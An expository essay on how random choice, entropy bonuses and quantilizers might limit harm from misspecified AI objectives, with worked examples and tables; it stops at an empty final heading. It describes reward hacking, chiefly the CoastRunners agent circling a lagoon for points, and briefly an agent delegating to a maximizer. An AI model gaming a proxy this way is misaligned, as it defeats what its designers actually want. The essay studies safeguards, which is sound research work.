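# Randomization and policy entropy as a hedge against misspecified objectives

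## Imperfect objectives and random choice: the basic ideas

An AI agent here means a program that picks actions to score well on some objective. Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they supply an approximation. An agent that drives the approximation as high as possible tends to settle on actions where the approximation is most wrong. One family of proposed safeguards gives up some of the score and makes the choice partly random. The agent might draw from a set of options that are all good enough, or it might earn extra reward for spreading its behaviour over many actions, as measured by entropy, a quantity from information theory. Both versions are open to the objection that a random draw can still land on a catastrophic action, and that a reward for entropy is one more quantity for the agent to maximize.

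### True objective, proxy objective, exploit

The *true objective* is what the designers actually want, expressed as a value for each action or outcome. The *proxy objective* is the imperfect stand-in that the agent receives or learns, and *misspecification* is any difference between the two. For a plan with a proxy score of 9 and a true value of 8, the misspecification hardly matters. An *exploit* is an action that scores high on the proxy because of an error in the proxy but is poor or harmful by the true objective, such as a plan with a proxy score of 10 and a true value of −50. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) writes the true value as the sum of the explicit reward that the designer wrote down and an implicit reward that the agent does not know. The implicit reward for this exploit is −60.

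The standard real example is a boat race, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They used reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) to train an agent to play the video game CoastRunners. Most people think the aim of the game is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the score comes from hitting targets along the route. The researchers had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

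The learning itself had worked. As DeepMind (2020) explains, the reward for hitting targets had changed which behaviour was optimal, so more training or a better algorithm would only have made the circling more reliable. Designers also cannot expect to avoid the problem by choosing a proxy that is merely close to the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a pair of reward functions *unhackable* if raising the expected value of one can never lower the expected value of the other. If the agent may use any random policy, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is unhackable only when one of the two is constant, and a constant reward is useless as a guide.

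A proxy can also look sound until an agent optimizes it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a text generator has three possible answers to a prompt, A, B and C. Before optimization, the generator produces A and B 49% of the time each, and C 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The proxy mixes true acceptability with a spurious feature that C has a lot of, and it scores the answers 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The proxy would look sound if checked against ordinary output, because A beats B on both measures and C rarely appears. But an agent that maximizes the proxy answers C every time, which lowers average acceptability from 0.74 before optimization to 0.40.

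### Policies, entropy and distance from a trusted starting point

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, it might give probability 0.7 to turning left at a certain junction and 0.3 to turning right. A policy is *deterministic* if, in each situation, one action has probability 1.

*Policy entropy* measures how spread out the probabilities are:

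$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

With natural logarithms, a deterministic policy has entropy 0, a fair coin toss between two actions has 0.69, and an even choice among 100 actions has 4.6. Engineers have used entropy for a purpose unrelated to flawed objectives. *The Role of Entropy in Guiding a Connection Prover* (2021), on automated theorem proving, adds it to the training objective because a policy trained on reward alone can become overconfident and stop exploring. The idea that entropy might also protect against a wrong reward needs a separate argument.

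A *base distribution* is a distribution over actions that the designers trust to be reasonably safe, such as human behaviour or an unoptimized model. In the three-answer example, it could be the generator's original frequencies of 49%, 49% and 2%. This distribution includes the bad answer, but the designers trust it because that answer is rare.

*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far a new policy π has moved from the base distribution π₀. It is the average, under the new policy, of the log of the ratio between new and base probabilities:

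$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

A policy that always answers A has a KL divergence of log(1/0.49), or 0.71, from the trusted source, while one that always answers C has a divergence of log(1/0.02), or 3.9. Both policies have entropy 0 because they are deterministic. Entropy measures only how concentrated the behaviour is, but KL divergence is also higher when the policy concentrates on something the trusted source almost never does.

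The *acceptable set* consists of the actions or plans that meet a stated standard on the proxy. With a threshold of 0.6, the acceptable set in the example is A and C. Exploits easily pass such a test because they have high proxy scores by definition. The standard can also be a range instead of a minimum score. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) state goals as a range of acceptable values for the expected totals, which they call an *aspiration*. For example, a shopping agent might aim to buy ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, at no more than one euro apiece. More than ten would be no better, so the agent has nothing to maximize.

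### The case against choosing at random

Suppose one action is worth 10 and another is worth 6. Tossing a coin between them is worth 8 on average, and no mixture is worth more than 10, because the expected value of a random choice is a weighted average of the actions' values. Icard (2019) argues more generally in *Why Be Random?* that some deterministic choice always does at least as well as any random one, because expected utility is linear in the probabilities of the actions. If two actions tie for best, a coin toss between them is permissible but gains nothing. *In Defense of Randomization* treats the point as well known for a single agent, though it argues that randomization has a place where two people are involved. The result also holds for tasks with many steps. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) note in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* that some deterministic policy is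 always optimal as long as the agent observes the full state of its surroundings, so they find it puzzling that algorithms requiring random policies perform so well.

So for a fixed and known objective, randomness at best does no harm and usually makes performance worse. It can help only if something about the objective is wrong or unknown, and even that is not quite enough. If the designers are unsure of the true objective but can assign a probability to each candidate, they can average over the candidates, and the average is itself an objective with a deterministic optimum. Icard's clearest exception is an opponent who learns the strategy before moving. In rock-paper-scissors against such an opponent, any fixed choice loses every time, and the best strategy is to choose each move with equal probability.

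When an agent maximizes a proxy, errors in the proxy can have an effect rather like an opponent's. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) observe in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that randomizing the agent's choice would achieve nothing if the errors fell on states at random. In cases such as the boat race, however, the errors are exactly where the agent prefers to go, because the errors make it prefer those places.

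### Three proposals

The simplest proposal is an *even draw from the acceptable set*. Everitt and colleagues analyse an agent that explores until it has seen every state, lists the states whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ, picks one of them with equal probability, and stays there. They call this agent a quantiliser, although it uses no separate trusted distribution. They speculate that in the boat race it would need to give up only about 20% of the score to choose from a large range of winning policies.

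A *quantilizer* in the stricter sense draws from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by the proxy. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as a formal version of "satisficing", settling for an option that is good enough. The announcement gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market that doesn't care whether it crashes the market. A quantilizer that draws from the best tenth of what human traders might do would still tend to make money, and it would crash the market at most ten times as often as those traders do, because no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. Carey points out that quantilizers range from imitation to maximization. At q = 1 the agent reproduces the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it picks the highest-scoring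 action that the distribution contains.

In the remaining proposal, the agent still maximizes, but its objective is expected reward plus an entropy bonus with coefficient α, in the notation of Eysenbach and Levine's *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021). This requires no threshold or trusted distribution. The resulting policy gives equal probability to equally good actions and exponentially less to worse ones, as *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes. In a one-step choice, if two actions differ by one point of reward, the better one is 2.7 times likelier at α = 1 and about 22,000 times likelier at α = 0.1.

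These rules can give very different results. The table applies each of them to the three-answer example, with percentages calculated from the scores and frequencies above.

| Rule | A | B | C (exploit) | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimized generator | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| Maximize the proxy | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Even draw, threshold 0.6 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.65 |
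| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0.88 |
| Entropy bonus, α = 0.1 | 41% | 10% | 49% | 0.62 |

All three random rules improve on the maximizer, but only the quantilizer improves on doing no optimization. It does so because the base distribution in this example makes the exploit rare. The even draw does not account for that rarity and picks the exploit half the time. The entropy bonus does not account for it either, and C remains the most likely answer because it has the highest proxy score. The ranking depends on the numbers in the example. With a hundred good answers above the threshold instead of one, the even draw would do very well.

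### One exploit among a thousand plans

The discussion from here on assumes that more favourable situation. An agent has 1,000 plans, and the proxy gives each of them a score. 100 plans pass the acceptance threshold. Of those, 99 are sound and have a true value of 8 each. The other is an exploit, with the highest proxy score of all 1,000 and a true value of −L, where L is the size of the harm. Nobody knows which plan is the exploit, because a designer who knew would remove it.

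A maximizer takes the exploit every time and gets −L. An agent that draws evenly from the acceptable set takes it 1% of the time, and its expected true value is

$$\frac{99 \times 8 - L}{100} = 7.92 - \frac{L}{100}$$

With L = 100, the even draw has an expected value of 6.92, while the maximizer gets −100. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the situation to a large heap of apples with a single rotten one, where a random pick is very likely safe. The comparison works when the possible harm is small, as it is with a rotten apple. With L = 1,000,000, the even draw has an expected value of about −9,992, although the chance of harm is still 1%. Randomizing makes disaster a hundred times less likely but does not make it less severe.

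A quantilizer with q = 0.1 and a uniform base distribution over the 1,000 plans draws from the same 100 plans, with the same 1% risk. If the base distribution instead comes from people who would choose the exploit once in 100,000 decisions, the risk is at most one in 10,000. With an entropy bonus, the exploit is the most probable single plan whatever the value of α, but its probability depends on α. When α is close to zero, the agent behaves almost like the maximizer. When α is very large, the agent chooses almost evenly among all 1,000 plans, which lowers the chance of the exploit to nearly 0.1%, but nine times out of ten it carries out a plan that failed the threshold.

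## When a random choice protects against error, and when it adds nothing

With the 100 acceptable plans, the even draw took the exploit 1% of the time, while the maximizer took it every time. The even draw differs from the maximizer in two ways. It doesn't always take the top-scoring plan, and it chooses at random. To separate the effects of these differences, we can add a deterministic agent that ranks the 100 plans by proxy score and always takes the one ranked 50th.

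### One spoiled plan, placed in three ways

Suppose an adversary knows the agent's rule and may spoil one of the 100 plans before the agent chooses. If the rule is deterministic, the adversary can predict the agent's plan and spoil it. The agent then loses every time, whether its rule is "take the top plan" or "take the 50th". If the agent instead picks at random, with equal probability for each plan, the adversary can only guess, and the agent loses 1% of the time. An uneven draw does worse, because it gives at least one plan a probability above 1/100, and the adversary will spoil the likeliest plan. So the even draw has the best worst case of any rule. Choosing a rule by its worst case is called a *minimax* argument. Programmers use the same idea when they make the sorting algorithm Quicksort split its list at a random element, so that no prepared input can reliably slow it down.

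Randomizing helps against an adversary only if the adversary has to act before the agent draws a plan. If the adversary can wait for the draw and then spoil the chosen plan, the agent loses every time.

Now suppose that chance places the spoiled plan. Each of the 100 is equally likely to be the bad one, and the proxy scores give no hint of which it is. Whatever probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_{100}$ the agent's rule gives to the plans, its chance of harm is

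$$\sum_i p_i \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{100}$$

because the probabilities sum to 1. All three agents lose 1% of the time.

Finally, suppose the error affects the plan with the highest proxy score, as in the boat race. The maximizer always takes this exploit, the even draw takes it 1% of the time, and the agent that takes the 50th plan never does. With the values used before, that agent earns 8, and the even draw earns less by an amount that grows with the harm.

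| How the spoiled plan gets its place | Take the top plan | Take the 50th plan | Even draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adversary who knows the rule | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Pure chance | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| The error raises the score to the top | 100% | 0% | 1% |

The percentages are the chances of choosing the spoiled plan. When the error is in the top-ranked plan, all of the benefit comes from not maximizing, and the randomness makes the result slightly worse. Randomness provides all of the benefit against an adversary.

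Taking the 50th plan is still not a good safeguard, because its 0% chance of picking a bad plan depends on the designers being right about where the errors are. If an error lifts a terrible plan only to 50th place, the fixed rule takes that plan every time it faces the same choice. The fixed rule beats the even draw only if the 50th plan has less than a 1% chance of being bad, and the designers would have to estimate that chance. The even draw's 1% needs no estimate, only the assumption that no more than one of the 100 plans is bad. Also, if the people or programs that propose the plans learn that the 50th always wins, they will start aiming for 50th place.

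### Why errors gather at the top

Overestimated options tend to rank highest, even when nobody has deliberately inflated the estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, give the standard explanation. An analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the chosen option's estimate is too high on average, because it came first partly because its error was favourable.

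In a simple example that Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, three options all have a true value of exactly zero. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who always picks it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With ten options, the expected disappointment is 1.54. With 100, the same calculation gives about 2.5.

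The general proof is short. Write $\hat v$ for an estimate and $v$ for a true value. Call the option with the highest estimate the *pick*, and the one with the highest true value the *best*. The pick's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, and its true value is no higher than the best option's true value. Therefore

$$\hat v_{\text{pick}} - v_{\text{pick}} \;\geq\; \hat v_{\text{best}} - v_{\text{best}}$$

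The right-hand side averages zero, because the estimates are right on average, so the left-hand side averages zero or more.

The curse shrinks when the true values are far apart, since luck then has less influence on which option comes first. For three options worth −1, 0 and 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54. Smith and Winkler originally reported 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) traced that figure to a simulation error, so the curse fades more slowly than they first reported. It also shrinks when the options share their errors. If a faulty assumption raises every estimate by the same amount, it doesn't change which option comes first.

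However, a choice can disappoint without being a bad one. In the example with three worthless options, the analyst loses nothing by picking the top one, and a random draw would earn no more. Likewise, if 100 plans were all worth 8 and their scores had errors with a standard deviation of 1, the top score would average about 10.5, but the maximizer would still get 8. Picking the top score can lead to a bad choice when some scores are less reliable than others, because an unreliable score is more likely to be extreme.

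Suppose plans' true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Plan P scores 3 with an error variance of 1, and plan Q scores 4 with an error variance of 9. If the true values and errors are normally distributed, the best guess at a plan's true value is its score multiplied by 1/(1 + error variance), which gives 1.5 for P and 0.4 for Q. A maximizer of the raw score picks Q, although P's expected true value is much higher.

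Smith and Winkler make this correction by combining each estimate with what the analyst believed beforehand, and then pick the option with the highest corrected value. If the assumed distributions are right, the expected disappointment disappears. The optimizer's curse is a reason to distrust high scores, but because this remedy uses no randomness, the curse alone is not a reason to choose randomly.

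Ben-Haim asks where the distributions are supposed to come from, which is a serious difficulty for an AI agent with a flawed proxy. The correction lowers Q's score only because someone knew that the score was unreliable. If the designers don't know that a plan exploits the proxy, they will treat its score like any other, and the plan will still rank first. An even draw from the acceptable set doesn't require this knowledge, but it ignores any information in the scores about which acceptable plans are better.

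### Two candidate objectives

Sometimes the designers can list the possible errors, even if they can't say which one is real. Suppose an instruction has two readings, objective 1 and objective 2, and one of them is what the designers want. The agent has three actions:

| Choice | Value if objective 1 is right | Value if objective 2 is right | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
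| B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 5 on average | 5 on average | 5 on average |

If the agent must pick one action and cares about the worst case, it should pick C. But a coin toss between A and B does better, with an expected value of 5 whichever objective is right. No other mixture guarantees a higher expected value. If the agent takes A with probability p and B otherwise, its expected value is 10p under objective 1 and 10(1 − p) under objective 2, and the smaller of these is largest at p = 1/2. Moving probability c from the coin toss to C lowers the guarantee to 5 − c.

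A Bayesian, who assigns probabilities to whatever is uncertain and maximizes expected value, gains nothing by tossing the coin. If the two objectives are equally likely, A, B and the coin toss are each worth 5. If objective 1 has a probability of 0.6, A is worth 6 and the toss is still worth 5, so choosing the toss over A lowers the expected value by 1.

The minimax reply is that the agent's belief may be wrong. An agent that settles on A because it puts 0.6 on objective 1 gets nothing if objective 2 is right, while the toss still has an expected value of 5. John von Neumann's minimax theorem connects the two views by implying that the best guarantee available through mixing equals what a Bayesian would expect to get under the least favourable belief. In this example, that belief gives each objective a probability of 0.5, and the best action then has an expected value of 5. If the agent has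 probabilities it can trust, it should use them, and randomizing is at best harmless. Otherwise, the coin toss protects it against relying on bad probabilities.

The guarantee also covers only the average outcome. Whichever objective is right, the coin toss produces 0 half the time, whereas C never gives less than 4. This matters little when the bad outcome is 0. But if it is −1,000, the toss has an expected value of −495 under either objective, and even an agent that cares only about worst-case expectations should take C. The toss has a higher expected value than C only if the bad outcome is better than −2.

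### Does the guarantee survive the coin toss?

The toss has another problem, even when the bad outcome is mild. Suppose the coin lands heads, which means the agent should take A. The worst case of A is 0, and C is still available with a guaranteed 4. An agent that tossed the coin because it cared about the worst case now seems to have a reason to ignore the result.

Economists have argued about this since *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) described choices that don't fit any assignment of probabilities. In its best-known example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Many people don't care which colour they bet on but strongly prefer to bet on the urn with the known ratio. No probabilities for the unknown urn can explain this, because red and black cannot both have a chance below one half.

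Howard Raiffa replied in the same year that a coin toss removes the problem. The bettor chooses red if the coin lands heads and black if it lands tails. The bet then wins with probability one half whichever color is drawn from the unknown urn, so that urn is as good as the known one. Betting on red corresponds to action A, betting on black to action B, and tossing the coin to randomizing between them.

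Whether the argument works depends on how one evaluates the coin. Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, sets out two ways. One can hold the colour of the ball fixed and average over the coin, which gives an even chance for each colour. Or one can hold the coin fixed and look at the bet it leads to. Heads leads to a bet with unknown odds, and so does tails, so the coin has removed nothing. Saito considers both views legitimate, and he gives the agent a parameter δ between 0 and 1 for how far it believes that randomizing removes the uncertainty. For an agent that judges each action by its worst case, the value of the toss between A and B is

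$$\delta \times 5 + (1-\delta) \times 0 = 5\delta$$

The 5 is the worst case of the mixture, and the 0 is the average of the two separate worst cases. The toss beats C, which is worth 4, only if δ is above 0.8. Raiffa's argument assumes δ = 1.

Eichberger and Kelsey (1996), in *Uncertainty aversion and preference for randomisation*, found that whether agents prefer to randomize depends on the mathematical framework. They studied agents whose beliefs are non-additive, meaning that the weights on an event and its opposite need not sum to 1. Such agents can strictly prefer to randomize in the framework of Anscombe and Aumann, where each state of the world leads to a lottery with known odds. In a framework like Savage's, where the result of a coin flip is one more unknown fact about the world, they are indifferent to randomizing unless they prefer one randomizing device to another with the same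 odds. So using a framework that already treats the coin flip as a hedge does not prove that flipping the coin helps.

One way to choose between the two views is to check whether the draw comes before or after the state of the world is settled. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, accept that a later draw can even out the payoffs across states, but they argue that an earlier one cannot. They imagine someone who knows nothing about the weather in Athens or Beijing and tosses a coin to decide which city's temperature to bet on. The person ends up with a bet on unknown odds either way, and now has to think about two cities instead of one. In their model, people therefore dislike the early toss. A misspecified objective seems closer to the case where randomizing can help, because what the designers want is usually settled by the time the agent draws, even though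 the agent doesn't know it.

The remaining problem is sticking to the result. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, point out that someone who dislikes unknown odds will want to toss the coin again each time it lands, and might finally give up and take the known bet. In the A/B/C example, an agent holding A has a worst case of 0, while another toss looks worth 5. But if the agent can commit to the toss, the disagreement with the Bayesian largely goes away. Kuzmics had shown earlier that, for a broad class of models, an agent that randomizes and follows the result only makes choices that an expected-utility maximizer could also make. The coin toss between A and B fits this, since a Bayesian with even beliefs would be just as happy with it as with A or B.

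Kuzmics and colleagues also tested how people respond to a coin toss that commits them to a bet. Participants could bet on a white ball from an urn with a 49% chance of white, or on green or yellow from an urn with an unknown mixture of the two. Some could also choose to have a third party toss a fair coin after the experimenter had drawn the balls. The experimenter would then place the green or yellow bet for them, giving a 50% chance of winning. One pair of groups watched two short videos, one looking at the coin bet for each ball colour and the other for each side of the coin. In these groups, 23% of those with the coin option bet on white, compared with 58% of those who could only imagine a coin. Without the videos, the difference was small (37% against 45%). The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and the groups had only about 55 people each, but the result suggests that people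 value the hedge more when someone else carries it out. Another experiment, in *Uncertainty aversion and preference for randomization*, found no positive association between disliking unknown odds and liking to randomize, and some participants disliked both.

These experiments are about how people choose, so they can't show which way of evaluating the coin is correct. They do suggest that it matters whether a program can reconsider its draw, which designers control. A program can carry out its draw without reconsidering, which is hard for a person. If it can redraw whenever the result isn't the action it ranked highest, randomizing no longer protects against error, because the program will keep drawing until it gets that action.

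### Dividing instead of drawing

The dispute over the coin disappears if the agent can take both actions, each on part of the problem. The economist Charles Manski makes the case for doing this in public policy in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (2009). He imagines a disease, x-pox, that kills everyone who goes untreated. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If a health agency gives everyone the same treatment, either everyone survives or everyone dies. If it gives each treatment to half the people, exactly half survive. A single patient can't hedge this way, because each person can take only one treatment.

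For less stark cases, Manski uses *regret*, the difference between what a choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved. Suppose an existing treatment has a known value W, and a new one has an unknown value somewhere between L and U, with W in between. If a fraction β of people get the new treatment, the largest possible regret is (1 − β)(U − W) if the new treatment turns out better and β(W − L) if it turns out worse. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives

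$$\beta = \frac{U - W}{U - L}$$

He applies this to a school district where pupils complete 2.7 grades of high school on average. The district is considering a preparatory summer programme that could produce an average anywhere from 0 to 4. The formula puts 32.5% of pupils in the programme. As results narrow the range, the share for later year groups rises to 40%, 50%, 70% and finally 100%. Dividing the pupils limits the possible mistake and produces the evidence needed to correct it.

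The Bayesian objection applies here too. Manski accepts that a planner who maximizes expected welfare may or may not divide the population, depending on the planner's beliefs and on how welfare is measured. Dividing the population also means giving identical people different treatments, which some societies may find unacceptable even though those people had the same chance of each treatment beforehand.

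An even split is only sometimes the right choice. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity*, which summarizes work by Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal on investment, says that splitting evenly comes close to the best possible worst-case result when uncertainty about every option is high and similar. If one option is much better understood than the others, this reason for splitting evenly no longer applies.

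For AI agents, the nearest thing to a divided population is many copies of a program working on separate tasks. If 1,000 copies each draw independently from the 100 acceptable plans, about ten of them will take the exploit. When each copy can harm only its own task, this is a hedge, and the failures may reveal the exploit before it does more damage. But Manski notes that dividing fails when the consequences are shared, as with carbon emissions, which affect the whole planet wherever they come from. If one use of the exploit would harm everyone, 1,000 independent draws make the harm almost certain. The chance that no copy takes the exploit is 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000.

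### Random policies against unknown reward weights

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, extend the reasoning in the A/B/C example, which has two objectives and three actions, to agents that act over many steps. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and avoiding collisions, with unknown weights. The agent has recordings of an expert at work. It looks for the policy with the largest advantage over the expert under the worst possible weights, as if an opponent chose the weights to minimize that advantage.

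The solution is generally a *mixed policy*, in which the agent draws one deterministic policy at the start and follows it from then on. To find the mixture, the algorithm starts with equal weights on all features. In each round it computes the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy did poorly. At the end, it gives equal probability to the policies from all the rounds. In the A/B/C example, with the value under each objective as a feature, the algorithm might start with A, shift weight to objective 2 and pick B, then shift back, ending close to an even mixture of A and B. It never picks C, because for any weights either A or B is worth at least 5.

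Syed and Schapire prove that, with enough rounds and recordings, the mixture does at least about as well as the expert, whatever the true weights are. They also observe that at least one policy in the mixture must meet the guarantee alone, though which one does can depend on the unknown weights. In the example, either A or B is worth at least 5 under the right objective, but the agent can't tell which.

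The algorithm was tested in a simulation of a three-lane highway. One expert drove fast and was indifferent to collisions, hitting other cars 1.1 times a second. The learned mixture drove just as fast but had 0.5 collisions a second. Another expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, and the algorithm produced a driver that did not hit cars or leave the road. With no expert, the algorithm learned to drive at medium speed without collisions.

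Those improvements came from what the designers already knew. They had specified that speed was good and that collisions and leaving the road were bad. If they were unsure whether a feature was good or bad, they could include both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature reduces the guaranteed advantage over the expert to zero, so the algorithm imitates the expert.

The guarantee also weakens as the true reward gets further from the closest weighted sum of the listed features, and many exploits result from that difference. If the designers of the boat race had listed only hitting targets and going fast, no choice of weights would have rewarded finishing the course, and a mixture of policies built from those weights could have circled the lagoon every time.

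## Quantilizers: drawing from the best fraction of a trusted distribution

The mixed policy of Syed and Schapire protects only against errors that the designers can describe as weights on a list of features. A quantilizer needs no such list, because its designers instead supply a base distribution and limit how far the agent can move from it. Taylor released the proposal as a preprint in 2015. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence lists it as *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* among the papers from its 2016 workshop *AI, Ethics, and Society*.

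### How the draw works

A quantilizer starts with a base distribution D over actions, a proxy score U for each action, and a fraction q. It ranks the actions by score and keeps them from the top down until their base probabilities add up to q. It then draws one of the kept actions at random, with each action's base probability divided by q so that the total is 1.

The last action included may only partly fit. In the three-answer example with q = 0.5, C has the highest score and takes up 2 of the 50 percentage points available. A comes next with 49 points, but only 48 fit. Dividing by 0.5 gives C a probability of 4% and A 96%, while B gets nothing.

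The top fraction is a fraction of the base probability, not of the number of actions. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers*, a short introduction to the idea, worries that a very capable system could generate thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous action. If 50 of the 1,000 plans were variants of the exploit, all with high scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 and a uniform base distribution would pick one of them half the time. But if the base distribution predicts what people do, extra variants make no difference, because people who choose the exploit once in 100,000 decisions will still choose it that often, however many versions there are.

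No agent can score every possible action, so a working version would have to use samples. Another commenter suggests starting with a language model that the designers trust, sampling from it to estimate the score that marks the top fraction q, and then sampling until an action beats that score. Taking the best of N samples (best-of-N) is a simpler approximation. Sampling until an action beats the threshold takes about 1/q samples per action, or ten at q = 0.1 and a million at q = 0.000001. For very small q, the designers would want to train an agent to find such actions directly, but training a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

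### Why the risk grows at most 1/q times

The central result is a *probability-ratio cap*, a limit on how many times likelier any action may become than under the base distribution. For a quantilizer, the limit is 1/q:

$$Q(a) \leq \frac{D(a)}{q} \quad \text{for every action } a$$

Carey's proof covers each part of the ranking. Actions above the cut-off have probability exactly D(a)/q, and actions below it have probability 0. The action at the cut-off gets the remaining probability. This is at most D(a)/q, because that action and those above it have a total base probability of at least q, so giving each of them D(a)/q would bring the total to at least 1.

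Now let c(a) be a hidden cost, the amount by which the proxy overstates the true value of action a. Suppose it is never negative. Then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

A quantilizer's expected hidden harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, even if the designers don't know which actions are harmful.

In the 1,000-plan example with q = 0.1 and a uniform base distribution, the quantilizer has a 1% chance of choosing the exploit, ten times the base distribution's 0.1%. If the exploit does 1,000,000 units of harm, the expected harm is 1,000 for a draw from the base distribution, 10,000 for the quantilizer, and 1,000,000 for a maximizer.

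### In what sense a quantilizer is optimal

Suppose the designers require that the agent's expected hidden cost never exceed ten times the base distribution's, whatever the hidden cost turns out to be. All of the cost could fall on a single action, and an agent that took that action with more than ten times its base probability would violate the requirement. Any agent that meets the requirement must therefore take each action with at most ten times its base probability.

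The agent gets the highest expected score within the cap by giving the top-ranked action ten times its base probability, then doing the same for the next action, and continuing until the probabilities add up to 1. The result is a quantilizer with q = 0.1. This is another minimax argument for randomizing, because an agent that always took the same action would break the cap unless that action had a base probability of at least 10%.

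We can also use this argument to choose q. Suppose that, under the base distribution, proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the average hidden cost is at most 0.05. The top fraction q then has an average score of 10 − 5q and an average hidden cost of at most 0.05/q.

| q | Average proxy score | Highest possible average hidden cost | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 5 | 0.05 | 4.95 |
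| 0.1 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | 5 | 4.95 |
| 0.001 | 9.995 | 50 | about −40 |

Here q = 0.1 gives the best guarantee. Lowering q further adds almost nothing to the score, which is capped at 10, while the possible hidden cost keeps growing. If the average hidden cost under the base distribution could be as high as 5, the best choice would be q = 1, with a guaranteed value of 0, which is no better than doing nothing.

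To choose q this way, designers must estimate the hidden cost of the base distribution. This should be easier than estimating the hidden cost of an untried plan, since they can often observe how ordinary behaviour turns out. However, the quantilizer is optimal only if designers know nothing else about the hidden cost. If they know that certain actions are harmful, they can do better by excluding them.

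### What the guarantee rests on

A quantilizer can multiply the base distribution's risk by up to 1/q, so the base distribution must already be safe. If 5% of what people do in some situation is harmful, a quantilizer that draws from human actions with q = 0.05 could choose only harmful ones.

The choice of base distribution also determines whether a quantilizer will hand its task over to a more dangerous system. An agent designed to get only a good enough result might build a maximizer, because a maximizer would certainly get one. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will rarely do this if building a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution. This argument depends on a base that resembles human behaviour, whereas *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizers with a uniform base, among other decision rules.

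The proof also assumed that the hidden cost is never negative, meaning that the proxy may overstate an action's value but never understate it. Carey examines what happens without this assumption. He assumes that the implicit reward, the hidden part of the true value, averages at least −k under human demonstrations of the task. The idea is that a good teacher may leave something out of the written objective but will still show it by example. Which strategy has the best guarantee then depends on how good or bad the hidden part can be:

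| Hidden part of an action's value | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c, but possibly very bad | Quantilizer | Quantilizer's average score − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| Never below −c, but possibly very good | Maximizer or imitator, whichever guarantees more | Top score − c, or average demonstrated score − k |
| No limit either way | Imitator | Average demonstrated score − k |

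When the harm is limited, the designers can either maximize and accept the worst case, or copy the demonstrations. A compromise between the two guarantees no more than the better option does.

The case with no limits is the most troubling. Suppose people choose X and Y equally often, and X has a hidden value of −1,000,000 while Y has a hidden value of +1,000,000. The demonstrations look harmless because the two values cancel out, but an agent that chooses X 51% of the time has an expected hidden value of −20,000. Any departure from the demonstrated frequencies can be disastrous in this way, so only exact imitation is safe. Ordinary actions might be like this if small choices have large effects much later. Taylor found that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

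A quantilizer is therefore a good choice only when large hidden harms are possible and large hidden benefits are not. This assumption seems reasonable for a limited task such as running a factory, where the designers can list most of what they hope to gain but not everything that could go wrong. It is harder to defend for an agent with a broad, open-ended role.

### Carey's three experiments

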